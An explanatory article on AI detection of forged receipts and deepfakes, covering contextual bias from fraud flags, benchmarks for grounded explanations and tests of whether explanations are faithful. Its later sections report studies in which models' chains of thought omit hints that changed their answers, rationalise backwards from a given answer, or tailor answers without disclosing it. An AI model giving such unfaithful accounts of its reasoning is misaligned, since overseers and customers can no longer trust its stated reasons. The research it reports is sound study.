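| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
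| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison, since they differ only in whether the first step includes the sentence. When the first step left it out, GPT-5.1 improved by about 20 points and four other models by between 3 and 8, but Kimi-K2.5 dropped by about 5. For several models, much of the improvement came simply from working in two steps. Qwen3-Instruct did best when given everything at once.

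The second column is harder to interpret. Only GPT-5.1 did worse with the false sentence than with no sentence. The other models probably avoided this because the prompt that included the sentence also told every model to give priority to the picture. The wording of the sentence also mattered a great deal. When another model rewrote the false sentences for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1's accuracy with both picture and sentence was 68%. In its second call, the two-step procedure also tells the model to prefer a confident description to the sentence, which is bound to help when every sentence is false. The information in a claim file is usually true, so an insurer should expect a smaller benefit.

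In *Can We Entrust Justice to AI?*, Lee, Kang and Shin (2026) added irrelevant personal details to invented murder mysteries. The details shifted the reasoning of every model tested. A hostile relationship between the characters had much more influence than race or gender, which had relatively little. The largest model was the most stable, although several small models did better than much larger ones.

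An earlier opinion or a label of authority can have a similar effect. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), language models judged which of two answers was better, with an irrelevant label attached to each. Swapping the dates "2025" and "1950" shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30% on one collection and 16% on another, and a Gemini model's by 16% and 4%. The models' stated reasons never mentioned the labels.

Not all irrelevant text has this effect. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that completely irrelevant information hardly changed the performance of most models that judge whether requests are safe. The difference may be that random text does not favour any answer, whereas "1950" or "he hated the victim" does, and a record of fraud does so very clearly.

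### One receipt, two prompts

Suppose the insurer submits the driver's receipt twice, in separate sessions. The first prompt asks only whether the receipt is genuine or forged. The model notes that the digits in the total look slightly uneven and answers "inconclusive". The second prompt adds one sentence: "The claimant has two prior fraud flags." The model now answers "forged" and describes the same digits as a font mismatch. (The example is invented, but it resembles what the FBI examiner did with Mayfield's print.)

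The flags are real evidence about the claim, since people with a record of fraud may well be likelier to commit it again. The question is whether they are evidence for the person or system examining the receipt. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, gives a formal test. Let *E* be what the examiner observes and *C* the contextual information. Then *C* is irrelevant to the examination if both of these hold:

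*p*(*E* | forged, *C*) = *p*(*E* | forged)

*p*(*E* | genuine, *C*) = *p*(*E* | genuine)

Among genuine receipts, uneven digits are as common for flagged customers as for anyone else, and the same is true among forged receipts, so the flags are irrelevant to the examination. The photograph's having gone through a messaging app is relevant, because compression can make genuine digits look uneven. The details behind a flag could also be relevant. If the claimant's earlier forgeries all came from one receipt-making app, that changes what a new forgery would probably look like.

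Irrelevant information does harm when somebody else also uses it. Suppose that 1% of claims are fraudulent, that uneven digits are 5 times as common on forged receipts as on genuine ones, and that two prior flags are 10 times as common among fraudulent claimants as among honest ones. An investigator who receives a verdict based only on the digits can combine the two pieces of evidence correctly:

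1/99 × 5 × 10 = 50/99, a 34% chance of fraud

Now suppose the system has already included the flags, so that its report carries a weight of 50 instead of 5. The investigator assumes that the report is about the receipt, looks up the claimant's record and multiplies by 10 again:

1/99 × 50 × 10 = 500/99, an 83% chance of fraud

The flags have now counted twice, so a claim that is probably honest looks like a strong case for refusal. The mistake is hard to notice because the system gives the digits as its reason.

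Even when the flags are not used in any calculation, they can lower the amount of evidence the model needs before it answers "forged". Thompson modelled this effect for fingerprints with data from the FBI's 2011 study. At the examiners' actual threshold, an identification was about 500 times as likely for prints from the same finger as for prints from different fingers. A slightly lower threshold reduced that figure to about 250, and a much lower one reduced it to about 39. The examiner would still report an "identification" in each case. Similarly, error rates that a vendor measured with a neutral prompt do not apply to verdicts given after a mention of fraud.

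Some commentators reasonably counter that irrelevant context can make an examiner's conclusions more accurate, because suspects with other evidence against them are more often guilty. Thompson accepts that this can happen, but discusses a "criminalist's paradox" in which an examiner who becomes more accurate in this way may make the courts less accurate by leading them to count evidence twice. An insurer could legitimately use a system that combines the receipt and the claimant's record into one score for the whole claim, provided that it labels the score accordingly and nobody counts the record again afterwards.

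Flags may also come from the system itself. If its false positive rate were 2% and its errors were independent, about a quarter of honest customers who each submitted 50 receipts would get two or more flags. Showing the system those flags would let its past mistakes cause new ones.

### The remedies in software

| Remedy for people | Procedure for software | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding | Send only the file and a fixed, neutral question, without the file name, the claim form or the handler's notes | Easier |
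| Case manager | A separate program holds the claim file and forwards only the fields on an approved list | Easier |
| Sequential unmasking | A first call records findings and a score, which the system locks; a second call adds reference receipts, and the system logs every change | Easier to enforce, but the benefit varies by model |
| Blind verification | A different model examines the file without the first result | Easy to arrange, but independence is hard to get |
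| Evidence line-up | The same question goes out about this receipt and several genuine ones from the same till | Easier, if the insurer can get the receipts |

Software has a large advantage because a new session starts with no memory of the case, provided the developer has switched off any feature that carries information over. A human examiner who has heard about a confession cannot forget it. The insurer can also run the same receipt with and without the flags and compare the answers, whereas a person would remember the first attempt.

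Telling the model to ignore the flags is not an adequate substitute for removing them. Dror and colleagues told their experts to ignore the Madrid story, but four of the five still changed their answers. The prompt that produced GPT-5.1's 7.9% told it to prioritize the picture. Lee and colleagues found models calling a detail irrelevant when it had already influenced the conclusion. An added notice can even make a model easier to mislead. When Ahmed and colleagues added one saying that all documents were synthetic, Qwen3-VL-8B's reversals under pressure from a user citing specialists fell from 77.8% to 47.3%, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B became more likely to follow the fake prescription.

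The vendor's instructions need the same scrutiny as the handler's notes. A hidden prompt that begins "You are an expert at catching forged receipts" suggests forgery in every customer's cases. Some contextual information, such as the claimant's name on the receipt, is also part of the evidence. The insurer could blank out the name, but a detector might flag that change to the image as tampering.

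In Lai and Huang's software version of sequential unmasking, the second call does not receive the image, so it cannot correct errors or omissions in the first description. For receipts, it would be safer to pass the image again with the locked record and to treat any change in the described features as a warning.

Blind verification is the remedy most likely to give false reassurance, because a second copy of a model is not an independent examiner, and even different models may rely on the same shortcut. In many pipelines, the later model also receives the earlier one's verdict, as the second FBI examiner did. An extreme example is the explainer that receives only the word "forged" and a photograph.

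Agents that choose their own forensic tools may also introduce bias by looking only for signs of forgery. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models to work out a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers by proposing examples. The models often proposed sequences that fitted their current guess instead of ones that could refute it. Instructions adapted from remedies for human confirmation bias raised the share of rules the models discovered from 42% to 56%. An insurer could similarly require its agent to run at least one check that might clear the customer, such as comparing the total with other receipts from the same till.

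## Does the explanation describe evidence that is really there?

When the insurer's system gives a font mismatch as its reason, anyone with the photograph can check by zooming in on the total. The explanation is grounded if the digits are in a different font, even if the receipt is genuine or the detector responded to something else.

A tester can check one receipt by eye but needs a score to evaluate thousands of explanations. Some researchers compare the whole explanation with a reference text. Others match the objects and flaws it names, check it against flaws that people have marked, or have another model grade it. All these methods rely on somebody's account of what is wrong with the image.

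### Matching claims with a reference

The *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* scores entries on text similarity and on matching claims. *XPlainVerse* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026) describes the million-image collection behind the challenge, in which the fakes are edited real photographs. A model writes the reference explanation for each fake using the fake, the original photograph, the editing instruction and a list of the differences. The system under test receives only the image.

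For scoring, a language model breaks both explanations down into the things they name, such as a hand or a sign ("entities"), and the flaws they allege ("evidence claims"). Precision is the share of the system's claims that the reference supports. Recall is the share of the reference's claims that the system's explanation covers. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

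Suppose the reference for a forged receipt lists five flaws, and the system names four, two of which match. The system's precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/5, so its evidence F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44. Entity F1 is calculated the same way, using the parts of the receipt that the explanations name. It can be high even when a system points to the right digits for the wrong reason.

### The 2026 challenge

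The challenge drew 138 registrations. Its organisers ranked five finalists on 200,000 hidden test images, 90,000 genuine and 110,000 fake. Detection and explanation each counted for half of the final score. Entity and evidence F1 made up 60% of the explanation score, and text similarity and readability made up the rest.

| Team | Detection | Text similarity | Entity F1 | Evidence F1 | Final score |
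|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Sleuth | 0.942 | 0.706 | 0.528 | 0.421 | 0.761 |
| Antvengers | 0.948 | 0.696 | 0.508 | 0.394 | 0.755 |
| MSUteam | 0.934 | 0.700 | 0.499 | 0.393 | 0.746 |
| Team1 | 0.917 | 0.696 | 0.516 | 0.402 | 0.738 |
| HIT VIRLAB | 0.926 | 0.699 | 0.447 | 0.344 | 0.725 |

(Detection is the average of the F1 scores for genuine and fake images. Text similarity is for the technical explanations.)

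The winner, Pixel Sleuth, scored 0.94 on detection but only 0.42 on evidence. Wrong verdicts explain little of that gap. It gave wrong verdicts on roughly 6% of images, and even if all of those scored zero for evidence, the rest would average only about 0.45. Its plain-language explanations scored 0.98 for readability, so a lay user would find them easy to follow whether or not the evidence was there.

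The teams' text similarity scores hardly differ. The challenge measures similarity with BERTScore, which pairs each word in one text with the word closest in meaning in the other. "The shadow under the cup is too sharp" and "the shadow under the hand is too sharp" would get a very high score, although they describe different evidence. HIT VIRLAB has a slightly higher similarity score than Antvengers or Team1, but the lowest entity and evidence scores of any team.

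A text similarity of 0.70 is also weaker than it sounds, because even poor explanations score near 0.6. Narang and colleagues tested a small Qwen model from Alibaba that had no training for the task. It caught hardly any fakes and scored 0.07 for evidence, but its text similarity was still 0.59. Explanations of fake images tend to mention lighting, edges and texture, so even a bad one resembles the reference.

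The evidence score of 0.42 comes from a model that compares the system's explanation with a reference text and does not use the image. A real flaw that the reference omits therefore counts against the system, and an imaginary flaw that appears in both texts counts in its favour. For this reason, the score does not mean that 58% of the winner's reasons were invented.

People's descriptions do not match closely on this measure either. Narang and colleagues had five annotators independently describe the same 10 fakes, with the original photographs for comparison. When these descriptions were scored against one another, they reached only 0.50 for entities and 0.44 for evidence. The winner matched the references about as well as the annotators matched each other. But 10 images is a small sample, and the finalists could train on hundreds of thousands of references to learn what the reference writers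 usually mention.

That advantage may be larger because related models were used at every stage. A Qwen model was among the four that wrote references for fakes, another did the scoring in Narang and colleagues' own tests, and all five finalists used Qwen models to write their explanations. Several of the same researchers built the collection, devised the entity and evidence scores, and ran the challenge. An independent group could test the scores by checking a sample of the claims against the images.

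Explanations of wrong verdicts deserve a separate check. *MSU Team at the Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026* (2026) describes an entry with one model for explaining fakes and another for explaining genuine images. If the detector's verdict determines which model is used, a genuine photograph wrongly flagged as fake goes to a model trained only to describe flaws. The team's internal test of explanations, on 10,000 images, used only outputs with the correct verdict, so it did not cover explanations of wrong verdicts.

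### Flaws that people have marked

A tester can avoid reference essays by having people mark flaws from a fixed list. *TriDF* (Jiang-Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for 16 types of fake, including face swaps and cloned voices. The list covers quality defects, such as blur in a particular part of the face, and defects of meaning, such as impossible anatomy. A language model converts each explanation into items on the list. Coverage is the share of marked flaws that the explanation mentions, and the unsupported share is the share of the explanation's alleged flaws that nobody marked.

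In one test, the researchers told the models that every image was fake and asked only for the flaws. GPT-5 mentioned 44% of the marked flaws, but 65% of the flaws it alleged were unsupported. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a coverage of 55% and an unsupported share of 54%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 64% and 62%. At least 97% of each model's answers contained an unsupported flaw. (All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.)

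Longer answers tend to score higher on coverage. Jiang-Lin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about twice as much as the other models, which helps to explain why it found more of the marked flaws than any other model but also alleged many that nobody had marked. An investigator might accept a long list of alleged flaws and check each one, but a claims handler who takes four listed flaws as four independent signs of forgery could easily refuse an honest claim.

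### Inspecting regions before deciding

One way to reduce invented detail is to make the model examine parts of the image before it gives a verdict. Chen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Judge*, present a method that works on existing models without further training:

1. The model processes the image and a blurred copy. The program notes which areas receive less of the model's attention in the blurred copy, since those areas presumably matter for their fine detail.
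2. The program groups these areas into at most three regions.
3. The model inspects each region separately, with its attention steered there, and reports any irregularity and how strong the evidence is. It gives no verdict yet.
4. The program discards weak or repeated observations. The model then checks the rest against the whole image and decides.

The table shows results on the TriDF images for InternVL-3.5-8B, the model that improved most. Two simpler versions help to show which steps matter.

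| Procedure | Accuracy | Coverage | Unsupported share | Answers with an unsupported flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 41.8% | 2.7% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Prompt asks for evidence first | 51.1% | 13.7% | 85.5% | 99.3% |
| Model inspects eyes, nose and mouth | 51.8% | 21.0% | 67.3% | 80.1% |
| Full method | 54.6% | 22.4% | 64.1% | 78.8% |

The scoring counts every missed fake as 100% unsupported, so some of the improvement comes from the model catching more fakes. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because inspecting fixed parts of the face gave almost the same accuracy as asking for evidence first, but an unsupported share 18 points lower. Most of the benefit seems to come from examining regions one at a time. Choosing the regions by blurring adds a little more, at least on pictures of people.

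The other four models gained less. MiMo-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.9%, but its unsupported share stayed at 65% and its coverage fell from 23% to 11%. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy did not change noticeably, although its unsupported share fell from 94% to 87%.

The method takes about seven model runs per image and 48% more time. It also needs the model's internal attention values, which an insurer renting a commercial model won't have. Chen and colleagues caution that the chosen regions are places to look for evidence and do not show what caused the verdict.

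### A model that grades the reasons

Kuckreja and colleagues trained a grader, DeepfakeJudge, that takes the image itself as input. Six annotators first labelled 1,500 fakes. For each, they chose from a list of flaws, drew boxes around the affected areas and added short descriptions. They knew that every image was fake, and for edited images they also saw the editing instruction. Their agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). This agreement was apparently measured on only the 10 images in a shared pilot, because the annotators worked on separate sets afterward.

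GPT-4o-mini then turned the annotations into explanations rated 5, the top rating. Genuine images had no annotations, so a GPT model wrote their top-rated explanations without them. Another step produced four deliberately worse versions of each explanation, rated 4 down to 1, and an evaluating model sent back any version that did not seem to fit its intended rating. DeepfakeJudge learned from these examples to rate one explanation or choose the better of two.

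The larger version of DeepfakeJudge chose the intended explanation in 96.2% of pairs. On a smaller set checked by two human experts, it agreed with them 98.9% of the time, and its ratings of single explanations correlated with theirs at 0.95. For several reasons, these figures are less impressive than they look.

The human set contains only items on which both experts agreed, which leaves out the hard cases. The experts disagreed on 10 of the original 100 pairs. A general-purpose Qwen model with no training as a judge scored even higher on the human set, at 99.4%, which also suggests that the pairs were easy.

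DeepfakeJudge receives the true label along with the image. Many of the worst explanations reach the wrong verdict because their writing instructions required it. The judge can reject those without examining a single flaw, so its agreement figures mix the correctness of the verdict with the grounding of the explanation. An insurer could not use it in the same way on a live claim, where nobody knows the true label. If the insurer supplied the detector's verdict instead, the judge would probably favour persuasive explanations that support false accusations.

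Because the annotators are told the label, they may also see evidence that is not there, as the examiner in the Mayfield case did. They may, for example, find something odd in an ordinary shadow. In one top-rated explanation, the supposed flaw is that a man looks straight ahead instead of lowering his eyes in remorse. A direct gaze is not a visible defect, and the idea presumably came from the editing instruction.

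The prompt that produced the top-rated explanations of fakes also required at least four cues, one each about texture, lighting, geometry and boundaries. If a fake has one obvious flaw, an honest explanation would mention only that flaw. A judge trained on these examples may learn to prefer an explanation padded with three more.

### Evidence from heatmaps and forensic tools

A developer can supply the explainer with evidence rather than rely on its own analysis of the image or audio. This evidence can come from attribution methods, which show what influenced a detector, or from forensic tools, which measure properties of the file.

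Li and colleagues built a speech system that uses attribution, and checked the times cited in its explanations against the labelled synthetic stretches. The share of explanations citing a time range entirely within a synthetic stretch was 4.9% with audio alone and 49.2% with all the attribution evidence from one detector. However, the average overlap between cited and true times fell slightly, from 0.27 to 0.24.

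The two measures disagree because different guesses score well on each. Suppose one second of a four-second clip is synthetic. An explanation that cites the whole clip has an overlap of 0.25 but fails the first test. An explanation that cites a fifth of a second within the synthetic part passes that test but has an overlap of only 0.2. A tester needs both figures because a method can score well on the first test largely by citing very short ranges, as the attribution method LIME did when it reached 81.1% with an overlap of 0.16.

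Listeners' preferences were a poor guide to whether the explanations gave the right times. Twenty people, who knew that all the clips were fake, compared the explanations. They most often preferred the version that combined evidence from three detectors, and they rated it the most specific. But only 29.5% of its time ranges lay within a synthetic part of the clip, compared with 49.2% for the version based on one detector.

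Wang and colleagues built an image agent whose accuracy rose with forensic tools but fell with written reasoning. Across eight collections, its accuracy was 75.6% with neither, 82.6% with tools alone, 72.2% with written reasoning alone and 77.1% with both. A separate model checked the written reasoning from the version with both and flagged 9,881 of 25,588 samples (39%) as hallucinated. The check covered the text's logic as well as its descriptions of the picture and the tool results, so a flag does not necessarily mean that the text described a flaw that wasn't there.

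*Unlocking the Forgery Detection Potential of Vanilla MLLMs* (Zuo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example. Its system first prompts a general-purpose model to identify the likely type of forgery. If the model answers that part of the picture was copied from elsewhere in the same picture, a conventional program highlights repeated textures and passes the result to the model. On a collection of such forgeries, GPT-5's score for locating the altered pixels rose from 60.5 to 80.2, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The system also gave GPT-5 more specific instructions, so the highlighting may not account for all of the improvement.

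Evidence from a forensic tool is easier to verify than a heatmap because another examiner can run the same program on the same file and get the same map. The explainer may still misread the map, but a reviewer can catch that. A heatmap is more closely tied to the detector, which helps in checking whether the evidence caused the verdict, but it may highlight something unrelated to forgery.

### When there is no flaw to name

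All these measures suit edited photographs because only part of the image has changed. A fully synthetic portrait has no altered region. If it is good enough, it may also have no visible flaws, and the detector may rely on a faint statistical pattern across the whole image. An accurate explanation would then include the fact that there is nothing for a reader to see. If the reference lists waxy skin and odd lighting, that explanation would score close to zero, while an invented remark about waxy skin would score well.

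Even an edited image may show no trace of the edit. When people judged the edited images that Narang and colleagues kept for their collection, they called 44.9% of them real and 46.1% manipulated. A reference writer with the original photograph can always name what changed, but if the change left no trace, a system that sees only the edited version can match the reference only by guessing.

For genuine images, the references list natural details such as plausible shadows, which may really be there and still be worthless as evidence. If 95% of genuine receipts and 90% of forged ones have matching fonts, then "the fonts match" is a well-grounded reason with a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, which barely changes the odds of forgery. An explanation that cites the second font on a genuine receipt from the garage's till would also pass any test of grounding, because the second font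 is there.

Some evidence in documents can be checked without a reference explanation. Anyone can check DocShield's objection to the batting average on the baseball card with a single division. An insurer could have a program check such claims by adding up the items on the receipt or comparing the cited digits with the rest of the line. This would show whether the sum is wrong or the font differs, but not whether the driver or the garage was responsible.

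## Does the explanation give the real reason for the verdict?

A program that compares the digits on the driver's receipt can confirm that the total is in a different font, but not that the font is why the detector returned "forged". To find that out, a tester has to change the receipt and run the detector again.

An explanation is faithful if the evidence it cites is what caused the verdict. Three things should then be true:

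- Removing the cited evidence changes the verdict.
- The cited evidence is enough to sustain the verdict by itself.
- Nothing that the explanation leaves out can overturn the verdict.

Researchers commonly measure the first two as differences between scores. Let *s*(*x*) be the detector's score for "forged" on item *x*, from 0 to 1, and let *r* be the cited evidence.

Comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *r*)

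Sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*r* alone)

A faithful explanation of a "forged" verdict has a comprehensiveness well above zero, because the score drops when the evidence it cites is removed. Its sufficiency is close to zero, because the score hardly drops when only that evidence is left. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a lower value is better. The tester also removes things the explanation does not mention and checks whether the score drops.

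### Two edits to one receipt

Suppose the system gives the receipt a score of 0.97, calls anything above 0.5 forged, and cites the font of the total. A tester resets the total in the matching font, and the score falls to 0.95. The comprehensiveness of the explanation is therefore only 0.02. The tester then goes back to the original photograph and removes a compression trace that the explanation never mentioned, leaving the mismatched font in place. The score falls to 0.20, and the verdict becomes "genuine". (All these scores are invented.)

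If the edits changed nothing else, the explanation is not faithful. The verdict stayed the same after the font mismatch was repaired, but changed when the compression trace was removed and the mismatch was left in place. The second edit is necessary because the first is ambiguous on its own. If the font and the compression were each enough to produce a "forged" verdict, repairing the font would leave the score high even though the font was a good reason for the verdict.

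Differences between scores can also hide small effects near the ends of the scale. A score of 0.97 means odds of about 32 to 1, and 0.95 means 19 to 1, so repairing the font divided the odds by 1.7. Removing the compression trace divided them by about 130. The font affected the score, but far too little to be the reason for the verdict.

None of this shows that the receipt is genuine. The compression trace may be a sound clue, for example if an editing program left it, or it may come from the driver's messaging app.

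The main objection to such tests is that an edited item may be unlike anything in the detector's training data. This is a particular problem for forgery detectors, because repairing the font means retouching pixels, and retouched pixels are what the detector looks for. The score of 0.95 could mean that the font never mattered, or that the repair replaced one sign of forgery with another. Similarly, resaving the photograph to remove the compression trace may also remove other traces, so compression might not fully explain the fall to 0.20.

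Silencing part of a recording or cutting out a band of frequencies adds digital artefacts, which can make the "fake" score swing for reasons unrelated to the evidence. To avoid this when testing their speech explanations, Li and colleagues changed the amplitude of the cited region by just 1% and divided the resulting change in the detector's output by the size of the region. By this measure, regions cited with the help of all the attribution evidence from one detector were 22 times as influential as regions cited from the audio alone.

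The gentle edit avoids the artefacts but is a narrower test, because a detector can react to a 1% change in a region even if removing that region would not alter the verdict. Dividing by size also favours explanations that cite very small regions. This may partly explain why the attribution method LIME, which tended to cite very short stretches, scored 327 times as high as audio alone.

A control edit makes larger changes easier to interpret. *EviStress* (Jing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a face-forgery detector that divides each picture into small patches. A tenth of the patches carried 43.1% of the total relevance to the verdict. Removing the patches that most supported a verdict did more damage than removing the same number at random. If the damage had come only from patches being missing, both removals should have done about the same amount. A tester could likewise retouch a word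 on the receipt that isn't under suspicion and compare the effect with that of retouching the total.

An insurer with access to the garage's till could test the detector without retouching any images. It could print the same receipt with one font and with two, then save a photograph of each with and without the compression trace. All four files would be ordinary photographs of real printouts. The detector's verdicts on them would show what it generally responds to, but not what it responded to in the driver's own picture.

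Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. If changing one factor that the explanation doesn't mention also changes the verdict, that refutes the explanation. But nobody can test every factor an explanation leaves out.

### When one model decides and another writes

When a separate model writes the explanation, it can describe the image accurately without giving the detector's reasons for the verdict. All five finalists in the *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* had this kind of system. Their detectors relied at least partly on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, and Qwen language models wrote the explanations. A Qwen model might correctly describe a badly drawn hand when the detector had responded to a faint pattern across the whole picture. Training the explainer to describe hands better would raise its score without making its explanations reflect the detector's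 reasons any more accurately.

HIT VIRLAB's explainer was more likely than most to reflect the detector's reasons, because it received features from the detector as input. Its low evidence score does not measure faithfulness, because the organisers did not compare the explanations with the detectors. A team could have replaced its detector with one that reached the same verdicts for different reasons, kept its explanations, and received the same score.

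A tester can check a two-part system without looking inside either model by editing the evidence that the explainer cites and rerunning only the detector. The tester should leave the explainer out of the second run because it might produce a new justification for whatever verdict the detector gives.

Training can also change a model's reasons with little effect on its verdicts. Omni-Fake-R1, the detector from the Omni-Fake project, labels an item, locates any forgery and gives written reasons. In the last stage of training, Li and colleagues rewarded it for good answers. They report that leaving out the rewards related to explanation made the reasons much less similar to the reference texts but hardly changed detection. They conclude that this stage "mainly shapes the rationales rather than the labels".

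That conclusion is too broad, because the stage as a whole raised detection accuracy by about 4 to 6 points for each kind of material. It is also unclear what they removed, because their published reward formula has terms for format, label and location but none for explanation.

If the result holds, a developer can improve the written reasons without improving the detector, so good reasons are not evidence of good detection. Li and colleagues compared two separately trained models, so the result does not show whether either model's reasons influenced its verdict. To find out, they would have to take one trained model, change the evidence or the reasoning, and see whether the verdict changes.

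### Editing the reasoning

When a model writes its reasoning before its verdict, as Sun and colleagues' video system does, a tester can edit the text as well as the item. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes experiments in which Lanham and co-workers cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. How much the answer depended on the text varied considerably from task to task. For a receipt, a tester could replace "the fonts differ" with "the fonts match" and let the model continue. If it still concluded "forged", the sentence about the font was probably not needed. (The objection about unnatural inputs applies here too, since the model might never have written the altered sentence itself.)

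An agent's reasons are easier to test because much of its evidence comes as separate tool results. In the University of Siena's image system, for example, a tester can delete or reverse the detector result cited as decisive in the judge model's explanation, then rerun the model to see whether the verdict changes. But the model also receives the image as input, so the verdict could stay the same because of evidence missing from the explanation.

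Having an expert read the reasons does not replace such tests. Salamon and colleagues had one researcher check the reasons that six models gave for their verdicts on ten portraits, with five runs for each model. The researcher found no invented flaws, even in explanations of wrong verdicts, and Salamon and colleagues take this to suggest "genuine forensic reasoning". But the researcher checked only whether the reasons were plausible and fitted the pictures. Gemini was less accurate on images with the invisible watermark, so something that no auditor could see may also have influenced its verdicts.

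### Do models disclose what changed their answers?

Hint experiments test whether an explanation leaves out something that influenced the answer. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Researchers usually look for that mention in the chain of thought, the steps a reasoning model writes before its final answer.

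In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in a set of example questions so that the correct answer always came first. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the first option, but their explanations never mentioned the order. When the pattern led the models to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for it.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and co-workers tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length and detail did not indicate faithfulness.

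*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* also describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". Its written steps looked like a calculation, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had started from the 4 and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 to get there. An explainer given a photograph and the verdict "forged" could similarly work backwards from the verdict.

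These models are now old. Young tested 12 newer or comparable models with downloadable weights, using the same six kinds of hint and 498 multiple-choice questions. Five of the hints added text to the question, and they changed 10,276 answers. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often.

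The result depends heavily on the method used to judge what counts as an acknowledgement. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and compared it with a procedure that searched for keywords, then sent unclear cases to three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
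| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The difference is largest for the professor. The keyword search counts any mention of a professor, whereas Sonnet had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. A model can mention the professor and then write as though it had worked out the answer on its own.

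DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in this study, compared with 39% in 2025. This is weak evidence of progress because, as Young points out, the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and the new judge applied a broader definition.

Young also searched the final answers for the same keywords. On average, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this to mean that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one option, which left little reason to discuss hints in the answer. Either way, a customer who receives only the final report may never learn about a factor stated in the chain of thought.

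The most recent large experiment varies how the hint reaches the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models with downloadable weights for help on two-sided questions, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. Each model also received a hint about the user's preference, either in the user's message or in a tool result. The hint was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

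When an answer matched the preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to it. For all 15 models, such statements were less common when the information came from a tool than when it came in a message, and also less common when it came as raw material. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B. An insurer's agent that looks up a customer's claims history would receive it as raw records from a tool, which combines both conditions that made these statements less common.

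Part of the gap in disclosure rates between tool results and messages may be due to coincidence. In each condition, 43% to 58% of the counted answers matched the preference, but a model that ignored the information could also match it about half the time, and it would then have no influence to disclose. If tool results influence models less than messages do, more of the matches would be coincidences, and the disclosure rate for tool results would be lower even if the models left nothing out.

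Asking for disclosure does not reliably fix the problem. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer. With this instruction, the gap in undisclosed tailoring between information from tools and information in the user's message narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because undisclosed tailoring became more common with information in the user's message.

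### What hint tests can miss

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* cites Zaman and Srivastava, who caution that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. An explanation may leave out a factor for brevity and still describe the rest of the reasoning accurately. Some switched answers may also have nothing to do with the hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by counting only questions that the model first answered correctly, giving hints that point to wrong answers, and using open-ended questions so that the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by guessing.

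A high acknowledgement rate can be misleading too. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) points out that a model may mention a hint without using it, which also misrepresents its reasoning. A method that makes models mention hints more often may also make them pay more attention to those hints. The paper therefore reports separately how often models mention a hint, how often they use it, and how often they use it without mentioning it.

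For forensic systems, hint tests may well understate the problem. Most of the hints are sentences that a model can quote, but a compression trace is not text, and the model may be unable to describe it. Young's sixth hint, which moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, is the closest comparison because it added no text. It changed only 186 answers, and the 69.7% figure excludes them.

An explanation may also omit useful shortcuts. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A compression trace that usually leads to the right verdict is more like a helpful hint than a harmful one.

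A buyer can't simply look up how well a model does on such tests. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure faithfulness in different ways.

### Explanations based on measured contributions

One remedy is to calculate how much each input influenced the detector and give those results to the explainer, as NOTAI.AI does for text. Each input's contribution is a positive or negative number, measured in log-odds so that contributions can be added together. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues checked that the contributions add up to the detector's actual output and found an average error of about three millionths.

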